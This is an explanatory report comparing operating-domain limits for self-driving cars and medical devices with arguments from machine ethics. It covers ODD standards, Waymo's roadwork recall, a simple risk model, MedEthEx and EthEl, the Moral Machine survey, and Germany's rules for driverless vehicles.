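# Restricting where machines may operate, instead of building in judgement: self-driving vehicles and medical devices

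## What an operating domain is, on the road and in the clinic

If an automated car cannot cope with roadworks, its maker and regulator can keep it off roads where it is likely to meet them, or the maker can try to build a car that works out what to do there. Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, has experienced both. In June 2026 it began installing software that gave construction zones more weight against other freeway hazards, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the federal vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November, after they had again driven into roadworks.

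The ban narrowed the cars' operating domain, which is the set of conditions in which a maker designs an automated system to run or a regulator permits it to. Regulators of vehicles and medical devices mostly deal with unpredictable automated behaviour by restricting the operating domain. Researchers in machine ethics, the study of how to make machines take moral considerations into account in their decisions, have argued that machines in open settings will need moral reasoning of their own. At roadworks, for example, a car may have to either pass close to a road crew or brake hard in front of fast traffic, and either manoeuvre puts somebody at risk.

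### The domain of a vehicle

Engineers call a vehicle's operating domain its operational design domain, or ODD. The term comes from J3016, a standard vocabulary for automated driving published by the engineering society SAE International (2021). The standard defines an ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can include weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of particular kinds of traffic or road.

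The standard's examples show how narrow an ODD can be. One vehicle runs only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another system runs only on freeways with controlled access, in slow traffic and fair weather, where the lane markings are good and there are no roadworks. All of the conditions have to hold at once, so this second system is outside its domain when it reaches roadworks, even in slow traffic and fair weather. Elsewhere in the same document, however, SAE International describes a driverless vehicle that meets unannounced roadworks while inside its ODD. Including roadworks in the domain amounts to claiming that the vehicle can deal with them, and that claim may be wrong.

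An ODD describes the conditions a system is designed for, which may differ from the conditions on the road. *Road Vehicles* (2023), a standard for writing ODDs from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), separates these by adding two terms. The target operational domain is the set of real conditions in the place where a company means to deploy the system, and the current operational domain is the set of conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. For example, a maker might design a car for rain up to a certain intensity and then deploy it in a city where it sometimes rains harder. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything that can occur in the target domain. It asks instead for an objective boundary and a design that responds safely when the vehicle crosses it. The standard sets no requirements for how the vehicle should monitor the conditions.

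That monitoring is hard. The system must constantly check actual conditions against the ODD, as Aniket Salvi of the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS explains in Fraunhofer's *Operational Design Domain*, and a planned response can make an exit safe only if the system reliably detects the exit. The boundary can depend on weather as well as location. As a rule of thumb, German learner drivers are taught to keep a gap in metres equal to half their speed in kilometres per hour, which makes 50 metres at 100 km/h. If rain starts, 50 metres may no longer be enough, and an automated car needs time to open a longer gap. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* proposes two thresholds for this interval, one for the braking capacity the car must still have and one for the time it needs to become safe again. These thresholds determine whether the car drives on or carries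 out an emergency manoeuvre.

J3016 also allows some leeway in what counts as an exit from the ODD. If a system's ODD requires clear lane markings, a short faded stretch need not count as an exit, because the system can steer for a while by its map or by the car in front. The software determines when a temporary change like this has become an exit, and if the markings stay faded, it prompts the human to take over.

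### Who drives, and what happens at the edge

Driver assistance here means a system that steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises throughout. It is Level 2 of SAE International's six levels, which run from 0 to 5. An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that can do all of the driving within its operational design domain (ODD) without a supervising driver. ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the joint international version of the standard, applies the term to Levels 3 to 5. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system must handle its own failures and exits from its ODD, and a person in the car is only a passenger. A Level 5 system has no ODD and could drive wherever and whenever an ordinary competent driver could.

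Fallback is the response when a system fails or leaves its domain. A person may take over the driving, or the person or the ADS may bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which J3016 defines as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. A car that pulls off the road and parks meets this definition, and a car that stops in its own lane can also meet it.

Remote assistance is advice or confirmation that a person elsewhere sends to a driverless vehicle. The person might draw a path around roadworks, or look through the cameras and confirm that an object in the lane is an empty bag. The ADS keeps driving throughout. An industry body, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2023), likewise describes it as guidance without direct control of the vehicle.

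Remote assistance is therefore a weak safeguard against undetected exits from the operating domain, since the vehicle usually has to request it. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, said in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that frequent calls for help are a matter of cost, and that the danger is a vehicle that should have called but is "driving confused without realizing it". The delay on the connection also becomes a serious problem at 70 miles per hour, as the journalist Andrew Hawkins said in an interview for KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026).

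### The medical counterpart

Medical regulators draw similar boundaries. An indication for use states the patients, condition, setting and purpose for which a regulator has authorised a device. A contraindication is a circumstance in which nobody should use the device because the risk clearly outweighs any benefit. Off-label use means using an authorised product outside its indication.

Suppose that a regulator authorises a program to look for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays of adults in emergency departments. A doctor who runs it on a six-year-old's X-ray is using it off-label. Suppose also that scars from earlier lung surgery cause the program to make errors, and that its instructions exclude patients who have had such surgery. There is a known reason to expect harm to these patients, while there may only be a lack of evidence about the child, which calls for a different kind of caution.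 An ODD can mark the same difference, because ISO's format covers both what lies inside the domain and what the maker expressly excludes.

The two fields differ more over who sets the boundary and who must stay within it. On the road, the manufacturer sets the ODD. It usually reflects what the technology can do, but SAE International notes that it may also reflect business considerations such as likely revenue. J3016 is a vocabulary and imposes no requirements. A regulator can impose a tighter limit, as California did, or hold the company to the limit it chose. During an investigation, NHTSA (2025) did the latter by asking Waymo to state its ODD in each geographical area and whether the vehicle in each incident had been inside it. With driver assistance, the duty to stay within the domain falls mainly on the driver, who may know of it only from the owner's manual. With a Level 4 system, that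 duty falls on the ADS and the company that sends the vehicle out.

In the United States a device's manufacturer proposes the indication, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the evidence supports it. The manufacturer may not promote the device for other uses, but federal law generally leaves doctors free to use a lawfully marketed device off-label when they judge that a patient needs it. If a driverless car keeps driving outside its ODD, it has malfunctioned or its operator has misused it, whereas a doctor who goes outside an indication may be practising good medicine, for instance with a child whose condition no manufacturer has sought authorisation to treat.

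### Three claims about restriction

The case for restricting a domain can rest on any of three claims, which people often confuse. The first is that restriction reduces the number of hard situations a system encounters. The second, which is much stronger, is that restriction removes the need for judgement, meaning deciding cases that no rule made in advance settles. The third is that restriction moves the judgement to the people who draw the boundary.

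The claim about fewer hard situations is the easiest to support. Driverless people movers and airport shuttles have run for decades, which SAE International attributes to their simple domain, a fixed course with physical barriers that keep everyone else out. On such a course, the need for judgement has almost gone too. That is much harder to claim of a public road. The standards describe unannounced roadworks inside the domain, conditions that no ODD lists, and lane markings that fade gradually until the software has to treat them as missing. Each of these requires a decision on the spot, even if most of the decisions are easy and few raise moral questions.

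Judgement does seem to move to the people who draw the boundary. They have to decide how much rain is too much, or whether the evidence from adults is good enough for sixteen-year-olds. These decisions weigh safety against the interests of people whom the boundary would leave without the service or treatment. The people making them have time, can gather evidence and can be asked for their reasons. But they decide about kinds of situation before any has occurred, so they can only take account of what they foresee.

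It matters which claim is being made, because evidence for one does little to support another. A low crash rate inside a domain suggests that the system manages the situations it meets there. It does not show that those situations needed no judgement, or that the boundary was fair to the people left outside it. Building judgement in is also less of an alternative than it first appears. The Waymo engineers who changed the priority of construction zones made a judgement too, in advance and for every car in the fleet.

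### A simple model of the risk

A small model helps separate the ways a restricted domain can fail. The model is original to this report, and the figures used with it are invented.

R = (1 − e)a + e(1 − d)b + e·d·c

R is the overall rate of harm, here in harmful events per million miles. The share of operation outside the domain is e, and d is the chance that the system detects an exit and acts on it. The rate of harm is a inside the domain, b outside it when the exit is undetected, and c in fallback. The formula averages these three rates, weighted by the share of operation each covers. Those shares are 1 − e inside the domain, e(1 − d) outside it undetected, and e·d in fallback.

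Let a be 0.5, b be 50 and c be 5. If the car spends 1% of its miles outside the domain and detects 90% of exits, the three terms are 0.495, 0.050 and 0.045, and R is 0.590. The table changes one value at a time.

| Change | Inside the domain | Outside, undetected | In fallback | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (e = 1%, d = 90%) | 0.495 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.590 |
| More operation outside (e = 10%) | 0.450 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 1.400 |
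| No detection (d = 0) | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.995 |
| Harder domain (a = 1) | 0.990 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 1.085 |
| Harmful fallback (c = 50) | 0.495 | 0.050 | 0.450 | 0.995 |

Unenforced limits make e large. In the second row, the car drives no worse in any given condition than in the first, but the rate of harm more than doubles because people use the car where its maker did not design it to run. Better detection cannot fully make up for this. Even if the system caught every exit, R would be 0.95, since so many of the miles would be in fallback. Tightening the domain is likewise worth doing only if it changes where the cars drive. If a maker redraws the ODD to exclude rain and the cars still go out in the rain, the restriction has only moved miles from one column of the table to another.

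When d is small, more exits go undetected. The extra harm they cause depends on the gap between b and c, which is how much safer fallback is than carrying on unawares. In the first row, the car detects nine exits in ten, but the one it misses causes more harm than the other nine together.

Hard choices inside the domain increase the value of a. Since the car spends nearly all of its miles there, a modest increase in a does as much damage as losing detection completely. Enforcement does not help, because the system is already where its maker and regulator allow it to be. The remaining options are to improve the system or shrink the domain. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, a guide to assuring the safety of autonomous systems, recommends considering further restrictions when developers cannot demonstrate enough safety within the defined conditions. The guide asks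 them to show that the vehicle is safe inside those conditions (a), detects when they no longer hold (d), and then reaches a safe state (c). These three do not include e, the share of operation outside the domain, although the result is very sensitive to it.

The more harmful the fallback, the larger c is. When c equals b, as in the last row, detection has no benefit, and if c were larger than b, the car would do less harm by carrying on. The model probably understates this problem because it leaves out false alarms, in which a system falls back although it never left its domain. A more sensitive detector will usually raise more of them. Miles are also an awkward measure for a stopped car, which drives none while it blocks a lane. Hours would work better, and for a medical device the natural unit would be patients treated.

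## The argument that machines in open settings need moral reasoning

The people who define a machine's operating domain can exclude only the dangers they foresee. They may foresee nearly all of them on a fixed track with barriers, but they will miss some on a city street or in a patient's home. The argument for giving machines moral reasoning starts from these unforeseen dangers.

The ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen wrote the field's best-known book. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *Moral machines*, wanted autonomous systems to factor moral considerations into their decisions, at a time when the software controlling such systems was "ethically blind". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

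1. The designers of a machine that works in an open setting cannot foresee every situation it will meet.
2. Some of the situations they miss will be morally significant, because the machine's action could harm or wrong somebody.
3. Responses that the designers programmed in advance cover only the situations they foresaw.
4. The machine must therefore be sensitive to moral considerations itself, and use them to evaluate its options.

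This conclusion follows only if the machine is going to work in an open setting. Wallach accepts this in *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, where he writes that either developers build moral decision-making into autonomous systems or society must stop extending those systems to an ever-broader range of activities. The argument therefore allows restriction as an alternative, and much of the disagreement is about how many useful activities restriction would rule out.

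*Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) had earlier given another reason to expect surprises. Hundreds of engineers in different companies contribute to a machine, and perhaps none of them fully grasps how the assembled system will respond to new inputs. This problem is different from failing to foresee a situation, because a car whose designers do not fully understand it may behave oddly even at an ordinary row of cones. Moral reasoning might help when a car meets a layout of roadworks that nobody imagined, but it also adds software whose behaviour the engineers have to predict.

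Allen and colleagues also expected moral decision-making to widen the operating domain by letting companies deploy machines in settings that would otherwise seem too risky. If the moral software then failed, the machine would do harm in places where it would not otherwise have been.

### Degrees of moral capacity

The argument does not require machines to be conscious or have free will. Allen and colleagues set those questions aside and asked only how to make machines act as if they were moral agents.

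Wallach and Allen distinguish operational from functional morality. A machine has operational morality when its designers have anticipated the situations it will face and built in suitable responses, such as a child lock on a pill dispenser. Wallach explains in Yale Scientific that the moral significance of such a machine's actions lies entirely in the people who design and use it. A machine with functional morality can assess a moral problem and respond to it. A care robot that weighs a patient's wish to be left alone against the danger of a missed dose has some functional morality. According to Philosophy Now's *The Conscience Of The Machine*, a machine needs functional morality once its designers can no longer predict how it will behave with new inputs.

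They also place machines on two scales, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. A hammer has neither. An aircraft's autopilot has a good deal of autonomy but little ethical sensitivity. A program that gives doctors ethical advice has some sensitivity but almost no autonomy, because a doctor decides whether to follow the advice. Restricting a machine's operating domain limits where it can use its autonomy but does not change its ethical sensitivity. The case for restriction is that a machine in the right domain needs very little ethical sensitivity.

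The philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose use has good or bad effects, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Designers build a value into an implicit ethical agent, such as the alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. An explicit ethical agent represents morally relevant information and reasons from it to a decision, much as a chess program reasons about positions. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentions and free will, as an adult human does. Moor thought explicit agents were the sensible target for research.

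On this scale, a car that stops for a school bus because engineers wrote a rule requiring it is an implicit agent. Software that estimates the risk each manoeuvre poses to each road user, and weighs those risks against each other, is closer to an explicit agent.

### A medical system that learned from cases

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson made one early attempt at an explicit agent. In *Machine Ethics* (2007), they warned that neglecting the ethical side of what machines do could have serious repercussions. Their program MedEthEx gave advice on a single kind of dilemma, in which a health worker must either accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind.

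MedEthEx compared the two actions on three duties from medical ethics: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. Scores ran from −2, for seriously violating a duty, to +2, for satisfying it as fully as possible. In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic out of an irrational fear of medicines, though it would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him.

| Action | Avoid harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
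|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Accept the refusal | −2 | −2 | +1 |

Accepting the refusal scores only +1 for autonomy because a decision made out of irrational fear is not fully the patient's own. In the ethical judgement used as training data, the right answer was to try again. The program then used a learning method called inductive logic programming to search for a general rule that would reproduce the answers in all the training cases. Under the rule it found, a health worker should challenge a refusal if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate the duty to avoid harm or seriously violate the duty to do good. The frightened patient's refusal meets both conditions. If he had understood the danger and refused on settled religious grounds, the rule would have required the worker to accept his decision, even though he would probably die.

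The Andersons used the same approach in EthEl, a system that reminds elderly people to take their medication. A carer enters when each dose is due, how much harm missing it could cause, how much benefit the person could lose, and how many hours either would take. As the hours pass, EthEl recalculates how far each option satisfies or violates the three duties. It reminds the person when that becomes preferable to leaving them alone. If the person still refuses, it alerts the carer only when harm or a considerable loss of benefit is close. For example, if missing a heart drug could do serious harm within four hours, EthEl would alert the carer within that time. It might never send an alert about a vitamin pill, because missing one would do almost no harm.

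A device that only minimised the risk to health would call the carer at every refusal. EthEl does better because it also weighs the person's right to refuse, which makes it a fair example of moral considerations improving a machine's decisions. It is much weaker evidence for the argument about unforeseen situations, because the Andersons knew in advance which choice EthEl would face, and people supplied the figures. None of EthEl's inputs covers a woman refusing her pills because the last dose made her vomit. Its moral reasoning was feasible partly because its domain was so narrow.

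Wallach describes two ways to build a more general system. In a top-down design, engineers program in a principle, such as the utilitarian principle of seeking the greatest good for the greatest number. To apply it, a machine would need extensive knowledge of the world and of human psychology, and a huge amount of computation. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns from experience. MedEthEx combined the two approaches, drawing its duties from ethical theory and its rule from cases.

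In *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni (2017) point out a further difficulty with learning by watching people. A car that imitated drivers would pick up common habits, including speeding and tailgating, and would see very few of the cases that matter. They cite a rate of 77 injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013, and estimate that a car would have to follow one person for several lifetimes to learn ethics this way. Allen (2011), in *The Future of Moral Machines*, himself called the prospect of machines that could follow moral principles remote. Language models have since become able to discuss such principles fluently, but acting on them in traffic is a different ability.

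### Unavoidable crashes and the Moral Machine

The philosopher Patrick Lin and the transport researcher Noah Goodall based their case for moral reasoning in vehicles on crashes. Even a very good automated car will sometimes be unable to avoid a collision, and choosing what to hit can be partly a moral decision. Goodall's work also shows why a simple rule might not be enough. A car that only minimised damage might aim for the cheaper of two neighbouring cars, and that car's owner could reasonably object.

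Lin's point about programmers is more persuasive. Human drivers react by reflex in an emergency, and people make allowances for that. Programmers have time to get the decision right, so Lin holds them more responsible for a bad outcome. He also defends trolley problems, in which a person must choose whether to let a runaway trolley kill five people or divert it so that it kills one. He says they help isolate the questions of whether the number of deaths matters and whether killing is worse than letting die.

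Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology turned dilemmas like these into an online survey called the Moral Machine. Each scenario showed a driverless car that could not stop, and the respondent chose between two outcomes that differed in who would die. The scenarios varied the number of victims and their age, sex, fitness and social status. They also varied whether the victims were people or pets, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve. According to Rigley's *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* (2022), the survey collected 39.61 million answers from 1.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

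Respondents worldwide most clearly preferred to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences differed between regions, and the preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

The researchers first presented these findings only as a description of what people chose on a screen. The experiment later inspired proposals for cars that would decide by something like a public vote. In Rigley's summary, Hubert Etienne objects to this step because the respondents were disproportionately tech-savvy, they gave quick reactions rather than considered judgements, and the survey invited them to choose on grounds such as gender and social status, which he regards as morally irrelevant. Rigley is most persuaded by Etienne's distinction between what people believe and what is right, and less by his wider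 opposition to automated vehicles.

The same distinction limits the use of dilemmas as tests. If engineers find that their software agrees with the survey's majority 95% of the time, they have measured its agreement with average opinion. They could treat that figure as a score for ethics only if they already knew that the majority was right. Average opinion may not even be consistent. In another study, which Etzioni and Etzioni describe, most respondents wanted other people's driverless cars to sacrifice a passenger to save more pedestrians, but wanted their own car to protect its passengers.

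### How a vehicle decides

Heather Roff, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, objected more fundamentally that trolley cases misdescribe the decisions a vehicle makes. In *The folly of trolleys* (2018), Roff expects automated cars to use something like a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing successive actions under uncertainty. The software never has complete information about the road, because sensors have a limited range, objects block their view and processing takes time. It works from a belief, a set of probabilities for the states the road might be in. It chooses the action with the best expected total of present and future rewards, takes in new observations, updates the belief and chooses again.

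In a much simplified example with invented figures, a car approaches a parked van, and its software estimates a 0.1% chance that somebody is about to step out from behind it. Slowing down counts as one unit of harm, because of the delay, and is assumed to remove the danger. Hitting somebody counts as C units. The software should slow the car whenever the expected harm of carrying on, which is the chance multiplied by C, exceeds one. If the engineers have set C at 100, the expected harm is 0.1, and the car keeps its speed. A camera then detects a shadow of a kind that is 50 times as likely when somebody is there. The chance rises to about 4.8%, which makes the expected harm about 4.8, and the car slows. If the engineers had set C at 10,000, the expected harm would have been 10 at the outset, and the car would have slowed before the shadow appeared.

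Nobody in this example has to choose between two certain deaths, and Roff is right that real driving rarely presents such a choice. She adds that developers would have to train a learning system on trolley cases hundreds or thousands of times, with the right answer already marked, but philosophers have not agreed on what it is. In one experiment she mentions, researchers let a drone crash more than 11,500 times so that it could learn to navigate, a method nobody would use to train a car on pedestrians.

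Her objection still leaves moral judgement in driving. The value of C is a decision about how much to delay passengers for the safety of people on foot, and it has an effect at every parked van in the city. Roff accepts this, and wants people to question the engineers about how they trade off objectives. She also concedes that something completely novel might confuse a learning system, which is close to the premise that Wallach and Allen began with. Such situations have since arisen on real streets, at school buses and at junctions under police control. Roff's remedy is better choices by designers, which works only for harms the designers thought to include among the costs.

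### Whether restriction and safety are enough

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), the philosophers Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued against seven reasons for building artificial moral agents, meaning machines that select their actions by moral reasoning. They also called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

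They deny that such machines are inevitable, because working in a morally charged situation is different from having a moral role. Their example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk of a heart attack. Lives depend on the call, but the human operator makes the decision. This is a good answer wherever a competent person is present and has time to decide. It works less well for a driverless car at 70 miles per hour, since remote assistance usually comes only when the car requests it. Machine ethicists can also accept that nothing is inevitable here, because the need for moral reasoning arises only if people choose to put machines in such places without an operator. Wallach's either-or already included this condition.

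Van Wynsberghe and Robbins observe that people have always made dangerous tools such as lawnmowers safe with guards and sensors, or by limiting where they may be used, without proposing to give them moral reasoning. They argue that if machine ethicists only want machines that do not hurt people, they should call those machines safe rather than moral. Defenders of machine ethics answer that safety is one value among several and can conflict with the others. When the patient refuses a pill, for example, the safest response may override a choice that is his to make. But a designer could settle that conflict in advance, as the Andersons largely did, so the defenders' answer shows that somebody must make a moral judgement, but not that the machine must.

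Their reply to the argument from complexity is the most relevant to operating domains. They say unpredictable behaviour is harmless if people restrict the context. Their example is AlphaGo, whose programmers may have no idea what move it will make next. This raises no moral problem, they argue, because AlphaGo can only play the board game Go. But Go is an unusually favourable example, because it has a complete set of rules and a bad move injures nobody. A city district in fair weather is also a restricted context, yet it still contains children, ambulances and roadworks. Restriction answers the argument to the extent that it removes morally significant situations, and on public roads it removes only some of them.

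Another argument for artificial moral agents is that they could refuse to take part in misuse. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a woman who has been drinking at home when her partner becomes violent. She runs to her car to escape, but it has a breathalyser and will not start. They use the case to show how hard it is to say what a good machine would do. It also illustrates the machine ethicists' premise, because a sensible rule fails in circumstances its designers did not have in mind. But it leaves open whether moral software would help. The car would need to detect that she was in danger, and a button that overrides the lock might help her more.

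They have shorter replies on the other three reasons:

- Public trust: it is inconsistent to call machines unpredictable and then expect the public to trust them. People should ask instead for openness about how a machine works, and for standards and certification.
- Better moral decisions than humans make: this assumes an agreed standard of right and wrong to judge the machine by. Handing moral decisions to machines might also leave people worse at making them.
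- A better understanding of human morality: people do not reason as ethical theories prescribe, so building a theory into a machine reveals little about them.

The missing standard looks like a serious problem for any machine meant to have general moral competence, but it matters less for a particular product. Legislatures already make binding rules on questions where citizens disagree deeply, such as assisted dying, and they could also make rules for how a car should treat pedestrians.

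### Law, owners and chance

Etzioni and Etzioni build their proposal on that idea. They argue that a car need not work out whether running a stop sign is ethical, because society has already decided through its laws. The owner should make the choices that the law leaves open. Since people rarely change default settings, they suggest an "ethics bot", a program that infers a person's values from records of their behaviour and instructs the car accordingly. For somebody who buys recycled paper and drives a hybrid, it might have the car switch off its engine at stops. Some situations would still fall outside both the law and the owner's preferences. For these, Etzioni and Etzioni propose that the car choose at random whom to harm, that no-fault insurance compensate the victim, and that the rules be updated if the situation recurs.

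This covers a large share of ordinary driving without the technology that machine ethicists need. It works less well where legislators left the law vague because they relied on drivers' judgement. Etzioni and Etzioni give the example of pedestrians, to whom the law requires cars to yield and a considerate driver also gives extra room. They would have the ethics bot set that margin from the owner's values, but the pedestrian, who is the one in danger, has no say in the setting. Etzioni and Etzioni reply that the law leaves open only choices that society does not consider significantly harmful. But legislators may never have needed to specify a distance, because human drivers could see a frightened child at the kerb and slow down.

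They also conceded that if machines replace humans and act truly on their own, the machines will have to make moral decisions. They proposed treating machines as partners of people, and contrasted Tesla's driver assistance with the fully driverless car that Google was developing. Their concession has become more important since 2017. Google's project became Waymo, whose taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

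### Changing the surroundings

Another way to avoid needing judgement is to alter the place where the machine works. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this envelopment. In industrial robotics, the envelope is the space within which a robot operates, and engineers arrange it to suit the robot's abilities. Floridi gives the example of the dishwasher. Manufacturers built a box in which a simple machine can wash dishes, so nobody had to invent a robot that stands at a sink. Robbins has extended the idea to artificial intelligence. He argues that before people rely on a system, they should know what data it was trained on, what inputs it should receive, what it is for, what outputs it can give and where its boundaries lie.

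An operational design domain (ODD) restricts a machine to places that suit it, while envelopment changes a place to suit the machine. The barriers around an airport shuttle are an envelope, and a highway authority could envelop motorways by fitting roadworks with transmitters that warn approaching cars. Roff gives a similar argument from the philosopher Allen Wood, that most people would never face a trolley problem if trolleys were safer, passers-by could not reach the switches and signs kept everybody off the track.

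Machine ethicists can reply that many places where people want machines are hard to envelop. Allen and colleagues noted in 2006 that service robots were leaving the controlled industrial sites where they met only trained workers. An envelope can also shift the burden onto people who gain nothing from the machine. Roff cites suggestions that driverless traffic may need pedestrian overpasses, or even "electric fences" to stop people crossing at street level. Building them would reduce the number of hard cases on a city's roads, but residents would have to walk further. The city would still have to make a moral judgement, before any car arrives, about whether that exchange is fair.

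### A moral operational design domain

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have proposed including such questions in the definition of the domain. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) starts from the idea that people should keep control of automated systems and responsibility for what those systems do. It adopts two conditions for this. The system must respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people, and at least one person who designs or uses it must understand its capabilities and its moral effects.

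An ordinary ODD describes where a system can operate, and a moral ODD adds where it ought to. The authors give the example of a hammer, which a person can use as a weapon but ought to use only for nails. For an automated vehicle, the moral reasons might include avoiding crashes, shortening journeys and giving older people more independence. These reasons can conflict. The authors want designers to identify them through interviews, workshops and studies of past cases, and to state them openly. An ordinary ODD might include the street outside a primary school at closing time because the car can detect children reliably. A moral ODD could exclude that street because parents and the school do not accept the risk, or include it because a disabled parent has no other way to collect a child.

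The harder task is to make the system respect the boundary. For physical limits, the authors point to geofencing, which confines a vehicle to a mapped area, and to aircraft software that blocks commands that would take the plane outside its safe limits. They offer nothing comparable for moral limits. They mention setting probabilistic guarantees on outcomes but doubt that these would hold in the real world, and they expect the boundary to stay blurred because people disagree and moral reasons are hard to measure. This weakness is practical as well as philosophical, because if nobody can say exactly where a car ought not to be, a regulator cannot count the miles it drives there as easily as the miles it drives in heavy rain after its maker has excluded heavy rain.

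Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore leave it to people to decide whether to depart from the moral ODD. This can work in their main driving example because a driver sits in the car and must stay alert throughout. A driverless taxi has no such person, so the decision falls to the company and the regulator before the trip begins, or to a remote assistant if the car's software detects that it should request help.

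## Rules for weighing harm in German law and in planning software

The Delft researchers wanted designers to state openly which moral reasons a vehicle should respond to. German law goes some way towards this. It confines driverless vehicles to approved areas and specifies what their software must prioritise when a crash is unavoidable.

The rules go back to an ethics commission that the transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, led the commission. According to Traffic Technology Today, its 14 members came from fields such as ethics, law and technology. The commission presented 20 guidelines in June 2017.

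### What the commission decided

According to *Ethical guidelines for self-driving automobiles* (2017), the guidelines make automated driving an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers do. In dangerous situations, protecting human life must come first. When an accident is unavoidable, the software must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. This rule excludes several preferences that people expressed in the Moral Machine survey, including sparing the young.

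The commission was more hesitant about comparing numbers of victims. In its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), published by the transport ministry (BMVI), it held that nobody can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question. It prohibited offsetting victims against each other, but accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It added that people involved in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not.

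The two statements about numbers are hard to reconcile. Perhaps the commission had timing in mind. Before anyone knows who will be in a crash, software that injures fewer people improves everybody's chances of avoiding injury. At the moment of the crash, the person whom the car hits in order to spare two others is plainly worse off because of the rule. But both descriptions fit the same software, because engineers write a rule for everybody in advance and the car then applies it to particular people.

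### Approved areas and a rule for accidents

In 2021 the German parliament added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act (current text in Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909). The government wanted to move driverless vehicles from trials into regular operation (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*). A vehicle needs registration and either a national operating permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) or a European type approval. It may then drive itself only in an operating area that a public authority has approved.

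The Bundesministerium der Justiz's ordinance *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022) sets out the details. The keeper, the person or company running the vehicle, draws the area on a digital map and applies for approval. The authority must find that the vehicle can manage the driving there, that the roads meet the vehicle's technical requirements, and that the vehicle will not endanger people substantially more than ordinary local traffic does. If the keeper uses the driverless function outside the area, the authority must withdraw its approval. The Act also requires the vehicle to recognise the edge of the area and stop there.

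The authority does not consider unforeseeable circumstances when it judges whether an area is suitable. The same ordinance requires the vehicle to respond appropriately to unexpected events, even sudden ones. German law therefore leaves unforeseen events to the vehicle, and these are the situations in which Wallach and Allen thought machines would need moral sensitivity.

The Act has a rule for some of these events. Under section 1e, the vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system that does three things:

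- It is designed to avoid harm and reduce it.
- If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, it takes account of their importance, and the protection of human life has the highest priority.
- If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, it gives no further weight to personal characteristics.

The ordinance sets out a procedure for this. The vehicle must detect other road users, bystanders, animals and objects, and predict how they will move. It must weigh the risks to every interest affected, then brake, swerve or make another suitable manoeuvre. When predicting movement, it must assume that moving vehicles can brake at up to 10 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car at 50 km/h stops in just under 10 metres. The calculated time to collision with anyone who has right of way must also be more than three seconds, unless the manufacturer can justify less.

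The ordinance also forbids a car from putting its occupants' protection ahead of that of people outside when it can save the occupants' lives only by endangering those people's lives. This bars a maker from selling a car with the promise that it will put its passengers first. The clause does not clearly require equal treatment, though, since it does not forbid putting the people outside first.

### Stopping before breaking the law

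Sometimes a vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as by crossing a solid line to get round a delivery van that blocks the lane. A human driver might cross after seeing that the road ahead is empty. The Road Traffic Act instead requires a driverless vehicle to put itself in a minimal risk condition, which the Act defines as standing still in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on.

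The vehicle then proposes a manoeuvre to its technical supervisor, a person who can remotely approve manoeuvres and switch off the driverless function. It also sends data on the situation, such as pictures of the oncoming lane. The supervisor must assess the proposal, and must approve it if the data are good enough to judge by and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. The car then drives itself round the van. The supervisor does not have to watch the journey continuously, so one person could supervise several vehicles.

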